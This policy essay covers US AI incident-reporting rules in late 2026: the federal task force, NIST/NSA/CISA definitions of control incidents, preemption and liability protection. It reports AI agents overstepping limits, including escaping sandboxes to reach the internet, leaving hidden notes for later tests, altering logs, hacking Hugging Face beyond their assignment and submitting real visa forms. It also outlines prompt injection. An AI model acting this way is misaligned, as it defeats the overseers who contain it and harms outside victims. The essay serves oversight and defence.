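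Other critics thought Amodei was asking for too little. Hashim and colleagues report that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo complained in October that Amodei wanted the industry to slow down but seemed unwilling to go first. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, wanted Anthropic or OpenAI to stop at once, though he accepted that a pause by one company could not last long. One reply is that a company that stops alone loses its lead to competitors who may be less careful. This is a good reason to want a law, but the argument also suited the interests of a company that was about to sell shares.

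In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again called for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

### The new Congress and state laws

The election made a federal AI law more likely, even though AI did not decide the election. Hashim expected Democrats to hold up to 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. He predicted that Congress would pass tough safety standards in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models.

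The prediction depends heavily on Trump, who had promised not to slow AI down. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Hashim's most optimistic count for the House was 261, so Democrats would need at least 29 Republicans there. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill because he hates losing and may blame the advisers who steered him to his current position. That is possible, but it is a guess about how Trump would react.

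Hearings are more certain, because a majority can hold them without the president's consent. Casar promised before the election to bring AI chief executives before Congress, and Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas Democrats would issue. Passing a law is harder. Newton pointed to the debate over social media after 2016, which never led Congress to pass meaningful rules and left most of the regulation to judges and juries.

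The dispute most likely to stop a bill is over whether a federal law should override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, included preemption in their FRONTIER Act. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, partly endorsed the bill in October. Many Democrats considered it a nonstarter because of preemption, according to Hashim and Irwin. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, who objected to preemption, announced a rival bill with a federal standards agency and an emergency switch that would let the government shut down models. Cantwell published a framework the same month that called for "constant oversight" and did not mention preemption.

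Supporters of preemption argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly build it to follow 50 sets of rules. The policy analyst Adam Thierer wrote that there would be no compromise or effective national framework unless Cantwell got serious about overriding state regulation of frontier models.

Opponents fear that Congress would replace the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois with a weaker one. Those laws also overlap so much that complying with all three costs less than talk of 50 different state laws suggests. But none of them clearly required companies to report the summer's break-ins, so their defenders can't claim that the states had solved the problem.

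Hashim expects a compromise with narrower preemption. Congress could, for example, override state rules on how companies test and report on frontier models but leave general consumer protection law alone. California's suit against OpenAI relies on general laws about business practices and nuisance, so it would probably survive a narrow clause, but a broad one could give the company a new defense.

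*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the midterms could lead to a federal standard that leaves differing state laws in place. Democrats have less reason to give up those laws than before November 3. But they still need the votes of four Republican senators and probably Trump's signature, and Republicans most want preemption of state laws in return.

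## Federal reporting rules and the turn to limited liability, October to December 2026

On October 9, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents at once, but did not say what counted as an incident or whom to tell. Within a week, it had put an official in charge of a reporting channel, and three agencies had published definitions. In November, it advised agencies to encourage reporting by limiting penalties.

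### The 120-day clock

The SI Force has until February 12, 2027, 120 days after its first formal meeting, to decide how the government should handle AI. The report it commissioned from the president's science advisers will address cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use technology, and "model control and accountability", as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The last subject covers agents that escape from their tests.

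The force can only offer advice by its deadline, and Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The new Congress will have been in session for almost six weeks by February 12, so lawmakers may have started answering the same questions.

The reporting channel that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is designing should cover breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems. People try to jailbreak public chatbots constantly, so Michael will need a threshold for what gets reported to keep the channel usable.

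One of the force's three subcommittees works on incident reporting and response, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026). The other two deal with infrastructure operators and law enforcement. The force met again on November 12, almost five weeks after it demanded immediate reports. Michael described progress on national standards for how developers report incidents and share security information, but the members adopted no rule.

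### What counts as a control incident

On October 16, NIST's AI testing center, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA took part although it had no visible role in the SI Force. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes.

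NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company.

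NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident covers anything that endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, as well as violations of the law or of policies on security and acceptable use. Cybersecurity incidents and control incidents often overlap, because an agent that escapes its limits may break into somebody's computer. But an agent can also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorized payment or moving a machine it should have left alone.

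A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, an agent might find an open route to the internet and not use it. Hoefer sees value in collecting near-misses because many of them together can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, while a single accident shows only one failure.

The agencies did not define "significant". They left common severity scores to future work and advised each company to set its own criteria. One company could therefore decide that an embarrassing event was not significant and report nothing, while another with a lower threshold could send the government thousands of trivial cases.

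In an October 20 press release, the NSA (2026) then described the term differently, writing that control incidents involve significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The joint document does not require an outside effect, and it refers to the operator's limits, not the user's intent. This difference could matter for the notes that OpenAI's agents left one another in May, which at first affected nobody outside the company. The joint document is the better guide because it contains the full definition and all three agencies wrote it.

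### Three cases

The table applies the definitions to two of the 2026 incidents and to a hypothetical attack.

| Case | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's visa applications | Yes, if 20 incomplete forms are "significant" | Probably not |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, at both companies |
| An agent that obeys an outsider's hidden instructions | No, unless it goes beyond them | Yes, if it endangers a system or data |

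Anthropic had told its model to fill in a practice copy of the visa form. Nobody had told it to submit the real one, so doing that went outside its task. Anthropic may never have written a rule against using the real form, but implicit limits count too. Hoefer also thinks the case looks like a control incident. The case is harder to call a cybersecurity incident because the State Department reported no compromise of its systems. The department could still argue that the applications broke its acceptable-use rules.

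The attack on Hugging Face was not "instructed". OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but not to attack Hugging Face, and the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that this was outside their assignments. The control incident also began before the attack. By May 26, a team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to, so under these definitions the company would have had something to report more than six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

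In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something an agent will read. Suppose a company asks an agent to summarize web pages, and one page contains invisible text telling it to email the company's files to a stranger. An agent that can't distinguish its operator's instructions from text on a page may obey. NIST, NSA and CISA treat sending the files as an instructed action because an adversary directed it, so it does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. If the agent also deleted the files, which the stranger had not asked for, the deletion could still count as a primary cause.

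The exclusion makes sense for research, since a model that someone has tricked needs a different fix from one that misbehaves unprompted. It works less well for deciding what to report, because a company may need weeks to find out whether hidden instructions were involved, and the owner of the stolen files will want to know about the theft either way. Michael's channel could cover such cases, since its planned scope includes hacks.

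The exclusion should not cover agents that take orders from other agents, though a developer might argue that it does. At OpenAI, one agent coordinated the others and sent out hundreds of assignments, so the agents that carried them out did have instructions of a kind. But the definition covers "one or more" agents, so it is natural to judge the group as a whole, and nobody outside the group told it to attack Hugging Face.

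### Evidence, shutdown and restart

The agencies arranged the ten practices to follow the stages of a company's response to an incident. Each stage corresponds to something that went wrong at OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Stage | Practices | A failure it might have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff readiness | OpenAI's agents used a software package service to exchange messages |
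| Detect | Monitoring; checks on the monitors | Anthropic missed a visa application in May, and 19 more followed in August |
| Respond | Evidence; shutdown | OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop a test after an alarm on June 27 |
| Recover | Stronger containment before agents resume | OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, and agents reached the internet the next day |
| Report | Contact with affected parties; notice to the government; public information | OpenAI waited four weeks to tell Services Australia about its agent |

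Much of the advice on preparation is ordinary computer security. Companies should give an agent only the access it needs, let it connect only to approved addresses and route that traffic through a monitored gateway. Other advice is specific to agents. Where possible, a company should use computing infrastructure only once, so that agents can't leave notes for later tests. It should assume that agents will often find and exploit its mistakes, and it should tell them clearly what is off limits, which Anthropic had not done in its hacking tests.

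Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems, which developers largely do. They also advise testing safeguards before using them, by having both people and AI systems try to defeat them.

Logs are weak evidence if agents can alter them, as OpenAI's agents did. According to Hoefer, companies should keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve other evidence and reconstruct what the agents did. They should then look for the root cause and write an after-action report.

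Anthropic's investigation shows why the root cause matters. In July, the company mostly blamed faulty test environments. If it had stopped there, it might have fixed the environments without addressing its models' recklessness.

Before agents resume work, the company should verify that containment holds and strengthen it. Senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart, after hearing about the risks. When OpenAI restarted its tests in July, it had closed the holes it knew of but evidently had not verified that no others remained. An executive who had to approve the restart might have asked for that check. This safeguard is modest, since OpenAI's executives had reportedly dismissed earlier safety warnings.

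### How voluntary practices could become binding

A company that ignores the practices breaks no federal rule, but doing so may weaken its defense in court. In a negligence case, a judge or jury has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, and a plaintiff could offer the government's list as evidence. The FTC could also use the list to argue that a company's safeguards were inadequate.

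California law offers a more direct route, since the state may accept equally strict federal guidance in place of SB 53's reporting rule. If California approved the guidance, a developer that chose this option would violate state law if it failed to meet the federal standard. But voluntary practices that let each company set its own severity scores are a poor substitute for SB 53's 15-day deadline.

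The government also has to convince companies that it will handle their reports fairly. Staff at NIST's testing center have been reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center is one of three bodies that the agencies want developers to share incident information with. Anthropic had told investors that it feared the government would treat it disproportionately, so it has reason to hesitate before giving the center a candid account of its failures.

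### What the task force advised in November

At the White House meeting on November 12, task force officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer. Regulatory liability covers consequences that agencies can impose, such as fines and orders, but not damages in private lawsuits. The officials thought older standards for acting against companies after cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. An administration official described this advice anonymously to Eastland for *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026).

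Eastland called the advice a turnaround. A month earlier, Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) had described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a member of the force, had also opposed exempting AI companies from liability. But he was defending private lawsuits, which the November advice would not affect.

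Accounts of the advice differ on whom it would protect. Eastland reports that it was meant to get AI companies to disclose critical incidents. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes protection for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. These companies would get at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily reported vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. EconoTimes, relaying Reuters, likewise refers to operators in banking, energy and emergency services.

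The difference matters a great deal to OpenAI and Anthropic. If one of their agents stole customer data from a bank, a regulator could normally penalize the bank for weak security. Under either the think tank's version or Eastland's, the bank could report the theft with less fear of a penalty, but the developer could benefit from the bank's protection only under Eastland's.

The think tank's version fits the force's reasoning better. If attackers now have much stronger tools, regulators' old ideas of adequate security may be unfair to victims, but that is no reason to forgive a developer whose own agent carried out the attack. The advice could still cover both groups, since a developer can report an incident voluntarily and in good faith. But the evidence that the White House meant to protect developers is weaker than Eastland implies with the word "turnaround".

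### Candor and carelessness

Candid reports help other developers avoid the same failure, but they also give regulators and plaintiffs evidence, as Hoefer warned. The threat of penalties can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. This matters because most of the delay in notifying victims in 2026 came before the developers knew anything had happened.

The summer's events only partly support the idea that fear of penalties kept companies quiet. Anthropic searched its own test records and published what it found without any promise of protection. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI later apologized for its handling of the Medicare portal and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Protection from fines would not have changed OpenAI's habit of waiting until an investigation was finished. Google waited nearly two months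 to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Google may have stayed silent because it feared liability, but it may also have feared bad publicity, which no agency can protect a company from.

The main objection to liability protection is that it may excuse negligence. The risk of a fine gives developers a reason to pay for properly isolated tests before anything goes wrong. If a prompt report cancels the fine, a developer might save money by keeping a poorly isolated sandbox and reporting any escapes.

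Both sides may be overestimating what federal agencies can offer companies in return for reporting incidents. Fischer and Presta write that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. Because companies already face so little penalty, limiting their liability won't persuade many of them to report.

Aviation regulators offer narrower protection. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to a program run by NASA, which does not regulate them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days, but not for crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI would have rewarded OpenAI for reporting its agents' forbidden internet access in May without excusing the attack in July.

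Congress took another approach in a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. It barred courts from admitting an incident report as evidence but let plaintiffs prove the same facts from the company's ordinary records. This lets companies report candidly while keeping them liable for their conduct, so it seems a better model than a year of reduced enforcement. Adopting it would require a new law, though, and the SI Force can only give advice.

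More reports would also solve only part of the problem. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone investigates incidents independently or uses the lessons to improve safety across the industry. The investigations that followed some of the 2026 incidents were voluntary and limited. According to Hoefer, GovAI also recommends that reporting rules cover near-misses and encourage early, candid reports.

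The European Union's experience supports GovAI's point about investigations. EU law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and OpenAI notified the office of the Hugging Face attack. Fischer and Presta report that the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all. The office could ask for more information, but as GovAI notes, the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation either.

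American agencies could use limited liability to fill this gap by offering lighter penalties only to companies that let an outside investigator examine their own decisions as well as their agents' behavior. This condition would make the protection more valuable to the public but less attractive to a company with something to hide.

### The FTC, the subpoenas and the states

The SI Force's recommendation does not bind the FTC, whose commissioners decide whether to sue a company. But FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson helps lead the force and could follow its advice without announcing anything, so outsiders might notice only that the FTC never brought a case. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

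The October subpoenas seek evidence rather than impose penalties, so a limit on liability would not by itself excuse OpenAI or Anthropic from answering them. For that, the FTC would have to withdraw or narrow the subpoenas. If the marketing materials it reportedly requested contained false promises to customers, a limit on liability for cyber incidents would not obviously protect the companies.

A 12-month limit would also create uncertainty for companies, because the federal government generally has five years to seek civil penalties. A company that reports an incident in December 2026 needs to know whether the protection is permanent for incidents reported during those 12 months or only delays enforcement until they end. If it only delays enforcement, an agency could wait and then use the company's own report against it. Agencies could settle this in written policies, but not through advice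 given at a meeting.

The White House task force cannot suspend California's laws, so Attorney General Rob Bonta can continue his suit against OpenAI whatever federal agencies do. Private plaintiffs can still sue for negligence. If OpenAI gives federal agencies a fuller account of its incidents than it gave Bonta, he could try to obtain a copy through the lawsuit, which gives the company a reason to tell the agencies less.

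The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives companies one protection that courts must honor. It shields them from liability for certain kinds of network monitoring and for sharing technical information about threats. OpenAI could rely on it when warning other developers how its agents had escaped, but it would not cover the break-in itself. EconoTimes reports that the law will lapse on December 11 under an act approved in September. Unless Congress extends it, companies will lose this protection while the SI Force is urging them to share more.

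### Where reporting stood in early December

Federal agencies also warned about people who deliberately attack with AI agents. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports that CISA issued an alert on November 30 about toolkits that let attackers move faster and hit more organizations. FBI director Kash Patel followed the next day with a six-step plan whose aims included streamlined reporting of intrusions. Under the October definitions, these attacks are cybersecurity incidents, not control incidents, because the agents do what their operators want. The attacks also help explain why the force would want to protect victims, since the government needs a power company under attack to report it quickly.

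The rules for developers had changed less, and federal law still did not clearly require them to report breakouts. The Pentagon's technology chief had said that by the end of November the government would publish an overview of the laws that apply to AI companies, according to Newsroom America. An overview could clarify companies' existing duties but not add to them. SI Force chairman Jay Clayton was still working with the accord's signers on shared standards, and he told the November meeting that more companies could join. New York's and Illinois's 72-hour reporting requirements take effect at the start of January, six weeks before the force's own deadline.
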